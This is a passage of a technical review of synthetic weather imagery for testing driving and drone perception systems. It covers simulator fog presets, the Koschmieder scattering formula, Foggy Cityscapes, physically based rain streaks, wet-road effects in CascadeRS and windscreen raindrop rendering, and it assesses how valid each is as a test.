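*CosFly* (2026) presents about 100,000 images for training drones to follow pedestrians. The images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. The project defines 15 weather presets and four times of day, for 60 combinations. The presets leave some of CARLA's weather parameters, including wetness and scattering, at their default values.

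Three of the presets look much the same in the finished images, and their settings explain why:

| Preset | Cloudiness (0–100) | Precipitation (0–100) | Fog density (0–100) | Distance at which fog begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 70 | 0 | 80 | 10 m |
| Dust haze | 70 | 0 | 70 | 12 m |
| Snow haze | 90 | 0 | 40 | 20 m |

The dust has no colour of its own and the snow has no flakes, so all three presets are versions of the same fog, and a system that passes the dust test has only been tested on fog.

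The night preset puts the sun 30 degrees below the horizon. In the overcast night example, the engine's fallback lighting makes the scene flat and low in contrast instead of dark. *CosFly* acknowledges that the metadata is the main way to tell that it is night. A real street at night has deep shadows and bright lamps, so an image like this is almost useless for testing night driving.

*FogDrive* (2026) also makes night in CARLA by lowering the sun, to 90 degrees below the horizon. It removed parked cars from every scene because CARLA treats them as part of the map, so the annotation software would have missed them. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) is more positive and says that Unreal's weather closely approximates real weather. It changed CARLA's code to adjust scattering, fog and sun angles, which may have produced better images than *CosFly*'s presets, but example pictures are weak evidence of physical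 accuracy.

*ALLUDE* (2026) makes fog more intense in Unreal by increasing its density and opacity and changing how quickly it thins with height. The intensity levels are low, medium and high, with no visibility distance given for any of them.

### Reading gauges through smoke

Ramírez-Agudelo, Shewatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality of gauge images captured in smoke and haze scenes*, used Unreal to render more than 14,000 gauge images at ten levels of haze and ten of smoke. Emergency crews may need to read a pressure gauge in a burning plant, and photographs of gauges at known smoke densities are hard to obtain. The team used an even fog layer for the haze and added drifting particle clouds for the smoke. The scenes also included the gauge's reflective cover glass.

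Two neural networks were trained to restore the clear image. The better one, AECR-Net, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 43 decibels on haze and 37 on smoke, compared with about 12 and 9 for an older method that uses no training. An automatic gauge reader that had failed on three smoky examples could read them after restoration.

The scores all come from artificial images, none from real smoke. That is a serious gap, because the networks may have learned to remove Unreal's particular haze. In the densest smoke example, the gauge is invisible to the naked eye, yet AECR-Net still produced a distorted dial. It may have filled in parts of the dial from its training images, which would be dangerous if it put the needle in the wrong place.

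### Rendered streets against real ones

Researchers can test how closely rendered streets match real ones by running a system trained on real photographs on both. Wrenninge and Unger did this with DeepLab v3+, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. It was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of photographs from 50 cities. Its mIoU was 78.8 percent on Cityscapes, 63.6 on *Synscapes*, 45.8 on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V and 23.9 on Synthia, an early game-engine dataset.

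Wrenninge and Unger take this as evidence that realism matters, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. On the Grand Theft Auto images, DeepLab scored almost zero for poles, trains and bicycles, and so did a version trained on those same images. The likely cause is missing or inconsistent labels. Without these three classes, the scores are about 66 for *Synscapes* and 54 for the game, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 12.

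*Synscapes* also uses the known settings of each image to look for causes of failure. Motion blur and the height of the sun affected DeepLab's results most.

Liu and colleagues trained a car detector on 3,000 images from each of six datasets and tested it on the others. BDD is a large American collection from many different cameras. The AP values were:

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on ISETAuto |
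|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| BDD (real) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Synthia (game engine) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| *Synscapes* (path tracing) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ISETAuto (ray tracing) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The detector trained on Cityscapes did slightly better on ISETAuto's rendered streets than on BDD's real ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap between rendered and real images is about as large as the gap between real datasets. That is encouraging for rendering, but it also shows how poorly detectors perform when the dataset changes. Part of the difference comes from labelling, since KITTI does not label small, distant cars. The results cover only cars, because the team found its pedestrian models less convincing.

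### Content and appearance

Researchers divide the gap between rendered and real images into an appearance gap and a content gap. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) defines the appearance gap as differences in texture, colour, lighting and reflectance. The content gap covers differences in which objects are in the scene and how they are arranged. The survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) recommends better renderers, sensor models and 3D objects for closing the appearance gap. A better renderer alone can't close the content gap, because it can't add objects that nobody has modelled, such as a particular kind of bus.

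The *Synscapes* results suggest that content matters a great deal. DeepLab's score for people was almost the same on real images (82 percent) and rendered ones (79 percent), but its score for buses fell from 89 to 16 percent. Trucks, buses and trains together account for about two-thirds of the drop in mIoU. Poor lighting would probably have lowered the score for people too, so the vehicle models are a more likely cause.

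*The Power of Light* tried to isolate indirect light by training detectors on rendered industrial parts and testing them on real photographs. Adding a white floor outside the camera's view, which reflected light onto the parts, raised the score by 5.1 points in dim light and 1.7 in medium light, but lowered it by 1.0 in bright light. Surrounding the parts with a complete virtual factory raised the score by another 15.6 points in bright light, but also changed the background. For a second camera, which saw only the white floor behind the parts in both cases, the factory had almost no benefit and lowered the score by 5.3 points in bright light. Much of the 15.6-point gain may therefore come from the more varied background.

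The closest match between real and rendered scenes comes from Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*. They rebuilt recorded drives inside a detailed virtual copy of two South Korean districts, with each vehicle replaced by a similar model in the same place. A generative model then repainted the rendered images to look like photographs. Three detectors trained on real images produced these scores (mean AP, in percent):

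| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

Repainting recovered between 15 and 27 percent of the loss. The rest comes partly from remaining differences between the repainted images and photographs, and partly from the corners of the vehicles' boxes, which were off by an average of 0.57 metres. Because the scoring used the vehicles' real positions, this error would have lowered even a perfect detector's score.

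Appearance mattered far more when Lim and colleagues used the images for training. FCOS3D scored 6.9 percent on real streets when trained on the rendered images, 33.9 percent on the repainted ones and 37.6 percent on real ones. Repainting closed 88 percent of the gap between rendered and real images, although the vehicles were in the same slightly wrong places. A method that makes rendered images good for training may therefore do much less to make them valid for testing.

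## Synthetic fog

Adding fog to a photograph keeps the real vehicles and buildings that a rendered street may lack. Most programs that do this use a formula based on Harald Koschmieder's 1924 theory of visibility. The formula works well for uniform fog in daylight, provided that the program has the distance to everything in the picture.

### The scattering formula

As light travels from a car to the camera, the droplets remove a fraction β ds of it over each short stretch ds. The attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, is higher in denser fog. If the fog is equally dense and equally lit everywhere, scattered daylight adds βA ds over the same stretch, where A is the airlight, meaning the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The light I therefore changes at the rate

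dI/ds = β(A − I).

If the car sends out light J and is d metres away, the solution is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

Fog multiplies the contrast between an object and the airlight, (J − A)/A, by the transmission t.

The meteorological optical range, or visibility, is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, 2017).

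At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03. A car 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22 percent, of its contrast, and one 150 metres away keeps about 1 percent. Suppose both cars are dark, with a linear-light value of 0.1, and the airlight is 0.8. The nearer car then has a value of 0.64 in the foggy image, and the farther one has a value of 0.79, almost the same as the airlight.

### From a clear photograph to a foggy one

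The hardest input to obtain is the distance at every pixel. A stereo camera gives distances in metres but leaves gaps on blank surfaces. Lidar, which measures distance with a laser, is more accurate, but KITTI's scanner covered fewer than half of the pixels. A neural network can estimate depth at every pixel from a single photograph, but many of these networks give relative depth, which orders objects from near to far without giving their distances in metres.

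Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, warn that driving datasets usually store the distance from an object to the image plane, whereas the formula needs the distance along the line of sight. At 45 degrees from the camera's axis, the line-of-sight distance is 1.41 times the stored one. A building there with a stored depth of 50 metres is 71 metres away, and at a visibility of 100 metres its transmission should be 12 percent instead of 22.

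Sakaridis and colleagues estimate the next input, the airlight, from pixels that are bright in all three colour channels, because these usually show the sky. The fog gets the wrong brightness or colour when the method selects another bright surface or the photograph shows no sky. Under a cloudless sky, the method selects a blue pixel, which gave Hahner and colleagues bluish fog. Clear2Fog, the pipeline in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), uses the depth map to restrict the search.

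The program should then apply the formula to each pixel in linear light. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* that almost all published work on estimating or removing fog uses the stored pixel values instead. In a standard sRGB file, the dark car at 50 metres should have a value of 210 out of 255, and the fog 231. Blending the stored values gives 199 for the car, which is how it would look at a visibility of about 133 metres instead of 100. The same mistake makes a paler car, with a linear-light value of 0.5, look as it would at a visibility of 107 metres, so no single change to β corrects both.

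Converting a photograph back to linear light requires the camera's brightness curve. Ding and colleagues measured it for their stereo camera by photographing a white sheet at 20 brightness levels and recording the light with an optical power meter. They repeated this for every combination of exposure time and gain they had used on the road. Most driving datasets don't include these measurements, so testers have to assume the standard sRGB curve, which is an approximation.

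### Wrong depths at edges and in the sky

At a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74 percent of their contrast, and a building 60 metres away behind them keeps 17 percent. If the edge in the depth map lies a few pixels outside the pedestrian's real outline, a strip of the building also keeps 74 percent and forms a less foggy border around the person. If the edge lies too far inside, fog covers the pedestrian's arms and shoulders. A detector may react to both effects, which do not occur in real fog.

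Transmission should be practically zero in the sky. Stereo matching fails on a blank sky and a laser gets no reflection from it, so the depth map has a gap there. If the program fills the gap with the depth of a nearby roof, a patch of clear sky remains above the house. A depth estimator with a maximum range of 80 metres causes a similar error. At a visibility of 600 metres, the sky then keeps 67 percent of its original contrast. When the dataset labels the sky, the program can set the transmission there to zero.

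Rendered scenes avoid depth errors. Hahner and colleagues added fog to the rendered *Synscapes* images and found that the complete depth maps eliminated the artefacts that such errors cause.

### Foggy Cityscapes

Much of the research on artificial fog builds on Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues made several years before ACDC. They started from the Cityscapes street photographs, whose stereo depth maps contain large holes and errors. Their program discarded depths where the colours in the left and right images disagreed. It then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a plane to the depths in each patch. Patches with too few reliable depths used the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, a filter smoothed the transmission while following the edges in the photograph.

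The dataset has five versions, with β at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre. These correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. The foggy images have the same labels as the clear ones, including labels for objects that the fog almost completely hides.

Fog added to sunny scenes, with their sharp shadows, did not look much like real fog, so the team selected photographs with an overcast sky. It also required the airlight to come from a pixel labelled as sky. Of the 3,475 photographs with detailed labels, 550 met both conditions. The team made another 20,000 foggy images from photographs with coarser labels, without applying this selection.

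To test the synthetic fog, the team took a network trained on clear Cityscapes images and trained it further on 498 of the selected foggy ones. They then ran it on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs of real fog, about half taken with a mobile phone and half from the web. Its mIoU rose from 34.9 to 37.8 percent. When the fog was made with a simpler method of filling holes in the depth maps, the network reached 36.2 percent, so better depth helped a little. With a constant learning rate, however, all the networks trained on foggy images scored below the original 34.9 percent.

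### Dense fog is harder to imitate

Most of the Foggy Driving photographs show fairly light fog. For a successor dataset, Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues drove around Zurich and collected 3,808 images of real fog (*Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, 2018). They made detailed labels for 16 images of dense fog, a number that later grew to 40.

The filter used to make the fog in Foggy Cityscapes copied edges from the photograph into the transmission even where the distance did not change, so a pattern on a flat wall could make the fog in front of it look uneven. An improved filter also uses the labels of individual objects, because a boundary between two objects is more likely to mark a real jump in distance.

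The team trained another network, RefineNet, on each type of artificial fog and tested it on the 16 images of dense real fog. Without this training, its mIoU was 32.0 percent.

| Artificial fog used for training | β = 0.005 (600 m) | β = 0.01 (300 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| With the new filter | 33.4 | 31.2 |

Training with light artificial fog helped, but training with denser artificial fog made the network perform worse than training without fog, even though the test images showed dense fog. Hahner and colleagues found the same with rendered scenes, where training at β between 0.03 and 0.06 sometimes lowered the score below that of the clear-weather network. Differences of one or two points are uncertain with only 16 test images, but the two studies agree.

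The best result, 37.9 percent, came from combining artificial fog with 1,556 photographs of light real fog that the network itself had labelled. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues explain in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) that artificial and real images differ more as the fog gets denser. Dense artificial fog hides about as much of the scene as dense real fog but contains artefacts, while light real fog has the uneven structure that the formula does not reproduce.

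These experiments measure how useful the fog is for training, which is only indirect evidence that it is valid for testing. But they suggest that a tester should trust artificial fog less at a visibility of 50 metres than at 600.

There is better evidence that β ranks images correctly by fog density. The Zurich team trained a network on images with artificial fog to estimate β, then used it to rank their real photographs. They showed people pairs of photographs that were well apart in this ranking, and people agreed with the network about which one was foggier 89.3 percent of the time. This supports the ranking but doesn't establish that an image made to show 150 metres of visibility looks like real fog with that visibility.

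### What the formula leaves out

Real fog is often uneven. Ding and colleagues recorded more than 40 minutes of foggy driving near Edinburgh, and their estimates of β rose and fell as the car entered and left thicker patches. They also found that the colour of the sky varied across the image, especially at dawn, whereas the formula uses a single airlight. A program can imitate patches by dividing the line of sight into short stretches, each with its own β, and replacing βd with the sum of each stretch's β times its length. This requires a plausible 3D pattern of fog, which a photograph does not provide.

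The formula also treats light from an object as lost once a droplet scatters it. Fog droplets deflect most light by only a small angle, so some of it, often after several more deflections, still reaches the camera and lands on neighbouring pixels. Real fog therefore blurs outlines as well as reducing contrast. Fog made with the formula alone leaves a distant car pale but sharp, which may make the car easier to detect than it would be in real fog.

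The camera would also respond differently. Fog turns dark roads and buildings pale, so automatic exposure would adjust, while the artificial image keeps the exposure of the clear day. (In their recordings, Ding and colleagues switched off automatic exposure and white balance so that pixel values would stay comparable.)

The formula also multiplies the photograph's noise by t, so distant parts of the image become almost free of noise. A real camera would record new noise from the bright fog. For a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, that noise is 1 percent of the signal, about as large as the remaining contrast of the dark car at 150 metres. The artificial image may therefore still show a faint car that real noise would hide. Adding sensor noise after the fog reduces this error.

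### Fog at night

Sakaridis and colleagues note that airlight can generally be assumed constant only in daylight. At night, the light comes from street lamps, windows and headlights, so the fog is bright around each lamp and dark elsewhere. Light deflected by small angles creates the halo that drivers see around oncoming headlights. A program that applies the daytime formula to a night photograph may take the airlight colour from a street lamp and spread it over the whole street.

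The car's own headlights also light up the fog directly in front of the car, where their beams are strongest, and this bright veil obscures whatever is behind it. Their light crosses the fog twice, once on the way to a pedestrian and once on the way back to the camera. At a visibility of 100 metres, about 22 percent of the light gets through each 50-metre crossing. The camera therefore receives only about 5 percent of the light it would receive in clear air from a pedestrian 50 metres away who is lit only by the headlights.

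Specialised models for night haze allow the lighting to vary from place to place. A renderer that simulates scattering in the air can calculate the halos and the veil directly if the scene contains every lamp with its correct brightness and beam. For night fog, such rendering is a better starting point than applying the daytime formula to a photograph.

### How studies state the strength of fog

β has a physical meaning only if the distances are in metres, and much software uses other units. Albumentations' *AtmosphericFog*, a function in an image augmentation library, applies the formula with a default density between 1 and 3. It derives the depth from a pixel's position in the image, for example with a linear gradient, so the roof and the wheels of a nearby lorry can get different amounts of fog. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of a toolkit for robustness tests, sets every depth to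 1.0 unless the user supplies a depth map. The result is an even film over the whole picture, which its documentation recommends for early screening.

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) notes that studies use very different values for β, the coefficient that sets fog density. Foggy Cityscapes uses values such as 0.01 with depth in metres, while another study uses 2, 3 and 4 with estimated depth. If a program scales the depths in each image so that the farthest point is 1, a β of 3 makes the visibility equal to the distance to that point. The same β then gives a visibility of, for example, 50 metres in a narrow street and 500 metres on an open road.

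Words such as "heavy" are also an unreliable guide to how severe a fog test is. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) defines heavy fog as a visibility of 300 to 500 metres, but an excavator 30 metres away keeps at least 74 percent of its contrast in such fog. The dataset states the range in metres, so readers can at least see how mild the test is.

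In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model that plans a path and explains its decision in words. They used scattering coefficients of 0.3 for light fog and 0.7 for dense fog, which they equate with visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. These coefficients can't be per metre, because visibility is roughly 3 divided by the coefficient, which would give only about 10 and 4 metres. Visibilities of 500 and 100 metres correspond to coefficients of about 0.006 and 0.03 per metre.

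A different unit of depth does not resolve this, because light and dense fog would need different units. If one unit stands for s metres, the visibility is 3s/0.3 in light fog and 3s/0.7 in dense fog, which requires s to be 50 metres in the first case and about 23 in the second. *Lost in Fog* states no depth scale, and neither does the follow-up by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), *When and How Severely*, which repeats the two coefficients without giving any visibility. The coefficient may be an opacity or apply to rescaled depths, but the description does not make this clear.

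This limits what the results mean. In the dense fog, the average distance between the planned and the actual path rose from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, and the explanation changed in 33.8 percent of cases. In 47.3 percent of cases, the planned path deviated from the plan for the clear image by more than 5 metres, on a measure that combines the deviations at all points on the path. In the light fog this figure was 18.1 percent, about the same as for the weakest image noise in the study (18.8 percent), so the light fog had hardly any effect of its own. The model clearly reacted to the dense fog, but the results do not show that it copes with a visibility of 100 metres.

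Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, chose the visibility first. They set it to 75, 50 and 30 metres, which corresponds to β of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.1 per metre. Their program models droplets of different sizes, calculates how strongly each size weakens the light, and applies the resulting coefficient to KITTI photographs with depth maps. They added matching fog to the lidar data and measured the AP of two pedestrian detectors trained on clear data:

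| Visibility | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The camera detector's score fell by only 0.06 at a visibility of 30 metres, even though a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps just 5 percent of their contrast in such fog. Many of the pedestrians it detected may have been much closer, or the artificial fog may have been too clean and sharp. Scoring each distance separately and repeating the test with sensor noise added after the fog would help distinguish these explanations.

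## Synthetic rain, wet roads and snow

Rain is harder to add to a photograph than fog because it changes the image in several ways. Falling drops leave streaks, and drops too small or distant to see separately form a mist. Water on the road reflects cars and lamps, and drops on the windscreen refract light before it enters the lens. Snow appears both as falling flakes and as a cover on the ground. Many programs label their output rain or snow when it includes only one or two of these effects, so a tester should find out which ones an image contains.

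### The length and brightness of a streak

Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, use the Marshall-Palmer distribution, an empirical formula for the sizes of raindrops. For drops with a diameter of D millimetres in rain of R millimetres per hour, it gives

N(D) = 8,000 · exp(−4.1 · R^(−0.21) · D)

drops per cubic metre of air and per millimetre of diameter. Small drops always outnumber large ones, but less so in heavy rain. At 5 mm per hour, a cubic metre contains about 8 drops wider than 2 mm, and at 50 mm per hour about 120. Ten times as much rain therefore brings 15 times as many of these drops, and a program that simply draws more copies of the same streak gets the sizes wrong.

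Large drops also fall faster. A 1 mm drop reaches about 4 metres per second, a 2 mm drop about 6.5 and a 5 mm drop about 9. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a 2 mm drop falls 6.5 centimetres. If the drop is 5 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it leaves a streak 0.065/5 × 1,000 = 13 pixels long and 0.002/5 × 1,000 = 0.4 pixels wide. At 1 metre, the streak is 65 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, but probably out of focus.

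The streak is also faint, because the drop covers any one point for only about 0.3 milliseconds, or 3 percent of the exposure. For the rest of the time, the camera records the background. The light collected at that point is

I = (T − τ)·E_b + τ·E_r,

where T is the exposure time, τ is the time the drop covers the point, and E_b and E_r are the brightness of the background and the drop. If the background is asphalt with a linear-light value of 0.1 and the drop has a value of 0.8, the result is about 0.12. The drop covers less than half of the pixel's width, so the pixel itself brightens by less than a tenth. Against a sky with a value of 0.8, the streak disappears.

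Shortening the exposure from 10 milliseconds to 2 makes a rain streak one-fifth as long but five times as strong relative to the background. Garg and Nayar point out in *When Does a Camera See Rain?* that a photographer can hide or emphasise rain by adjusting exposure time and depth of field. Artificial streaks should look as they would at the exposure time of the camera in the test.

The drop in this example is much brighter than the asphalt behind it because it acts as a wide-angle lens. It gathers light from almost a whole hemisphere, and on an overcast day much of that light comes from the sky. Garg and Nayar filmed drops falling 3 metres in front of a board with six shades of grey and found that the drops' brightness did not depend strongly on the shade behind them. They also tested their optical model on an acrylic ball, and it predicted the ball's brightness to within about 3 of 256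 grey levels.

According to *GTAV-NightRain* (2022), most artificial rain datasets simply add white streaks to the image. This works reasonably well against dark asphalt but makes the rain too visible against the sky.

### Adding streaks to photographs

Garg and Nayar later rendered a database of streaks under many lighting and viewing directions. Columbia University's *Rain Rendering Pipeline* describes how their program inserts these streaks into a photograph. The user supplies a coarse depth map and the properties of the lights, the camera and the rain. A particle simulation computes each drop's path, and the program then adapts a streak from the database for each light source.

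Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) applied this approach to driving datasets in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. Their program estimates the light around each drop from the photograph, picks the streak that best fits the drop's size, and adjusts it for focus and exposure. It draws only drops wider than 1 mm.

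In rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24 percent of the drops appear at least one pixel wide to KITTI's camera. The program renders the rest as mist, using the scattering formula with a transmission of exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d), where R is the rain rate in mm per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. Visibility is then about 3.3 km at 5 mm per hour, 700 metres at 50 and 280 metres at 200. Even at 200 mm per hour, the mist is much thinner than the fog in most fog tests.

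Six object detectors scored between 12 and about 30 percent lower on KITTI photographs with artificial rain of 200 mm per hour than on the originals. Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, had larger drops on Cityscapes, and the worst scored 85 percent lower.

Tremblay and colleagues also used real rain images from nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Compared with clear weather, a detector's score roughly halved and a segmentation network's fell from 40.8 to 18.7 percent, although the segmentation test used only 25 labelled images for each condition. The real images show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, which the streak program doesn't add, but no visible falling rain. The artificial and real images therefore test different hazards.

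Training on the artificial streaks still helped a little, raising the segmentation score on real rain from 18.7 to 25.6 percent and the detection score from 16.3 to 19.7. The detector scored 32.5 in clear weather, so most of its loss in rain remained.

In a survey, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.77 and the streak images 0.44. The best artificial images, at 0.68, came from CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to turn clear pictures into rainy ones. Such images can still be poor tests, even when they look realistic to people. CycleGAN made convincing wet roads but hardly any falling rain, and it added the reflection of a pole to the middle of a street that had no pole. It also gives the tester no control over the amount of rain.

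### Wet roads and CascadeRS

A wet road scatters less light back than a dry one, so it looks darker wherever it doesn't reflect something bright. Water reflects more light at shallower viewing angles, which makes distant puddles look almost like mirrors. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, still water reflects about 10 percent of the light at a point 3 metres ahead, 45 percent at 10 metres and 76 percent at 30 metres.

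*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents CascadeRS, a program that adds these surface effects to photographs. It needs no training images of rain and works in four steps.

The program first adds reflections to the ground. A segmentation network finds the road, pavement and driveways, and the program mirrors the picture about the highest image row that contains ground. It then blurs the mirrored picture, brightens it near bright areas, and blends it into the ground at up to 75 percent strength.

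The second step adds puddles. The program generates their outlines from Perlin noise, a random pattern that graphics artists use for natural shapes, and keeps only the parts that lie on the ground. The puddles show the same kind of reflection, distorted by small waves and by ripples where drops land.

In the third step, the program adds fog with the scattering formula, plus a thin layer of mist close to the road. The fourth step adds rain streaks in ten layers, from long, bright ones near the camera to short, faint ones far away. One intensity setting from 0 to 100 controls the streaks, the fog and the wetness.

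The method produces plausible images but greatly simplifies the physics. On a flat wet road, an object's reflection should start where the object touches the ground. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a brake light 0.9 metres high on a car 10 metres ahead appears 40 pixels below the horizon, and its reflection should appear 220 pixels below the horizon. If the visible road ends 60 metres away, CascadeRS mirrors the image about a row 22 pixels below the horizon. The brake light is below that row, so the published formula never copies it onto the road. A tester who wants reflected brake lights would need to render them.

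CascadeRS draws each layer of rain streaks only where the objects in the photograph are at the matching distance, so a distant building gets only faint, short streaks. In reality, a drop 3 metres from the camera also passes in front of the building. The depth map is relative, not in metres, and the intensity setting does not correspond to millimetres of rain per hour.

### How real the rain looks

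Tijink and colleagues compared CascadeRS with three other methods on photographs from Cityscapes: the streak program by Halder and colleagues; Cityscapes-Rain, an existing set with streaks and fog but no wet surfaces; and TPSeNCE, a generative network that makes roads look wet but offers little control over the intensity.

In an online survey of 77 people, 61 percent of the realism ratings for CascadeRS were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 60 percent for TPSeNCE, 50 percent for Cityscapes-Rain, 34 percent for the streak program and 71 percent for real rain. When participants ranked the four methods on the same scenes, CascadeRS came first by a clear margin. The team had removed TPSeNCE images with obvious faults beforehand, so that method's results overstate its quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model which the team also used as a judge, ranked Cityscapes-Rain first.

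The FID scores below compare the artificial images with two sets of real rain, ACDC and RID (lower is closer).

| Images | Distance from ACDC | Distance from RID |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes without added rain | 117.8 | 132.0 |
| Streak program (Halder and colleagues) | 200.7 | 167.1 |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 150.8 | 148.0 |
| TPSeNCE | 111.9 | 113.6 |
| CascadeRS, average | 123.3 | 98.3 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 10 | 99.1 | 89.8 |

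In the first row, the streak program and Cityscapes-Rain on average made the photographs less like real rain than they were before. CascadeRS did too when its images were compared with ACDC, although its milder settings, up to about 50, brought them closer. Tijink and colleagues suggest that the ACDC scores are worse because many ACDC pictures show drops on the lens, which CascadeRS does not add.

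### Too hard or too easy

The most important result for testers is that the methods affect the same models very differently. Tijink and colleagues ran three segmentation networks, all trained on clear images, on each kind of synthetic rain and compared their mIoU with that on ACDC's real rain. The streak program lowered the scores far below those for real rain, while Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE left them close to the clear-weather level. A tester could therefore conclude that the same network fails or performs well in rain, depending only on the software used.

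The effect of CascadeRS was close to that of real rain on one network, SegFormer, but harsher on the other two, FastSeg and GCNet, especially at high intensities. An intensity calibrated on one network may therefore be wrong for another.

The team also added the effects one at a time, starting with streaks and fog. Adding reflections lowered segmentation scores the most, and adding puddles lowered them slightly further. This is a strong argument against testing with streaks alone. But the result doesn't show how much real reflections matter, because the reflections in CascadeRS are geometrically rough, and that roughness may itself cause errors.

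For object detection, the team ran DINO Teacher, a detector trained on Cityscapes. The results by object size show how an average can mislead (AP in percent):

| Images | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 40 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 100 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 46.8 |
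| Streak program, 60 mm per hour | 20.5 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 45.4 |
| Streak program, 100 mm per hour | 11.7 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 29.5 |
| TPSeNCE | 28.0 | 4.1 | 24.8 | 54.2 |

At its highest intensity, CascadeRS nearly matches real rain overall, but only because it is too hard for small and medium objects and too easy for large ones, and these errors cancel out. The streak program at 60 mm per hour gives almost the same pattern. A tester who can adjust the intensity can nearly always find a setting that produces the right average, so such a match is weak evidence that the rain is realistic.

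ACDC shows different streets through a different camera, so part of the drop from 32.2 to 19.1 may come from those differences and not from the rain. On the light-rain images in Cityscapes-Rain, the detector scored 35.6, higher than on the clear images, probably because the set covers easier scenes.

Training on CascadeRS images gave mixed results. When these images made up 9 percent of SegFormer's training set, its mIoU on real rain hardly changed (42.6 to 42.7 percent), but its IoU weighted by each class's share of the pixels rose from 78.2 to 80.6 percent. GCNet's weighted score rose from 72.4 to 79.6 percent.

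In a second experiment, with 30 percent rainy images, most of the improvement was on ground surfaces. SegFormer gained 10 points for roads and 13 for pavements, but lost 13 for buses and 11 for bicycles. DINO Teacher, which detects only vehicles and people, did not improve consistently. This pattern is consistent with CascadeRS's most distinctive changes being to the road surface.

### Drops on the windscreen

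A drop on glass acts as a small, strong lens. von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields*, model it as a piece of a sphere cut off by the windscreen. Their program follows a ray from the camera into the drop and out through its curved surface, and applies Snell's law both times:

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂,

where n is the refractive index, about 1.33 for water and 1 for air, and θ is the ray's angle from the surface normal. A ray that meets the curved surface from inside at 30 degrees leaves at about 42 degrees. Beyond about 49 degrees, it can't leave directly and reflects back into the drop.

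A nearly half-round drop with a radius of 1.5 mm has a focal length of only about 4.5 mm, so it shows the scene upside down. The program finds the colours in the drop by turning the photograph and its depth map into a cloud of coloured points and looking for the point nearest to each outgoing ray.

The camera normally focuses on the road, so drops on the glass appear as blurred discs. With a 1,000-pixel focal length and a lens opening 3 mm wide, a 3 mm drop 30 centimetres away is 10 pixels wide, and defocus blurs each point on it into a disc 10 pixels wide. If the camera is 5 centimetres from the glass, both widths rise to 60 pixels, and one drop can completely cover a distant pedestrian.

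On 450 KITTI images, the artificial drops lowered a detector's overall score only from 81.8 to 80.6 percent, but its score for pedestrians fell from 55.2 to 51.2 percent. In von Bernuth and colleagues' example picture, the windscreen is 30 centimetres from the camera. Drops on glass closer to the lens would probably lower the scores more.

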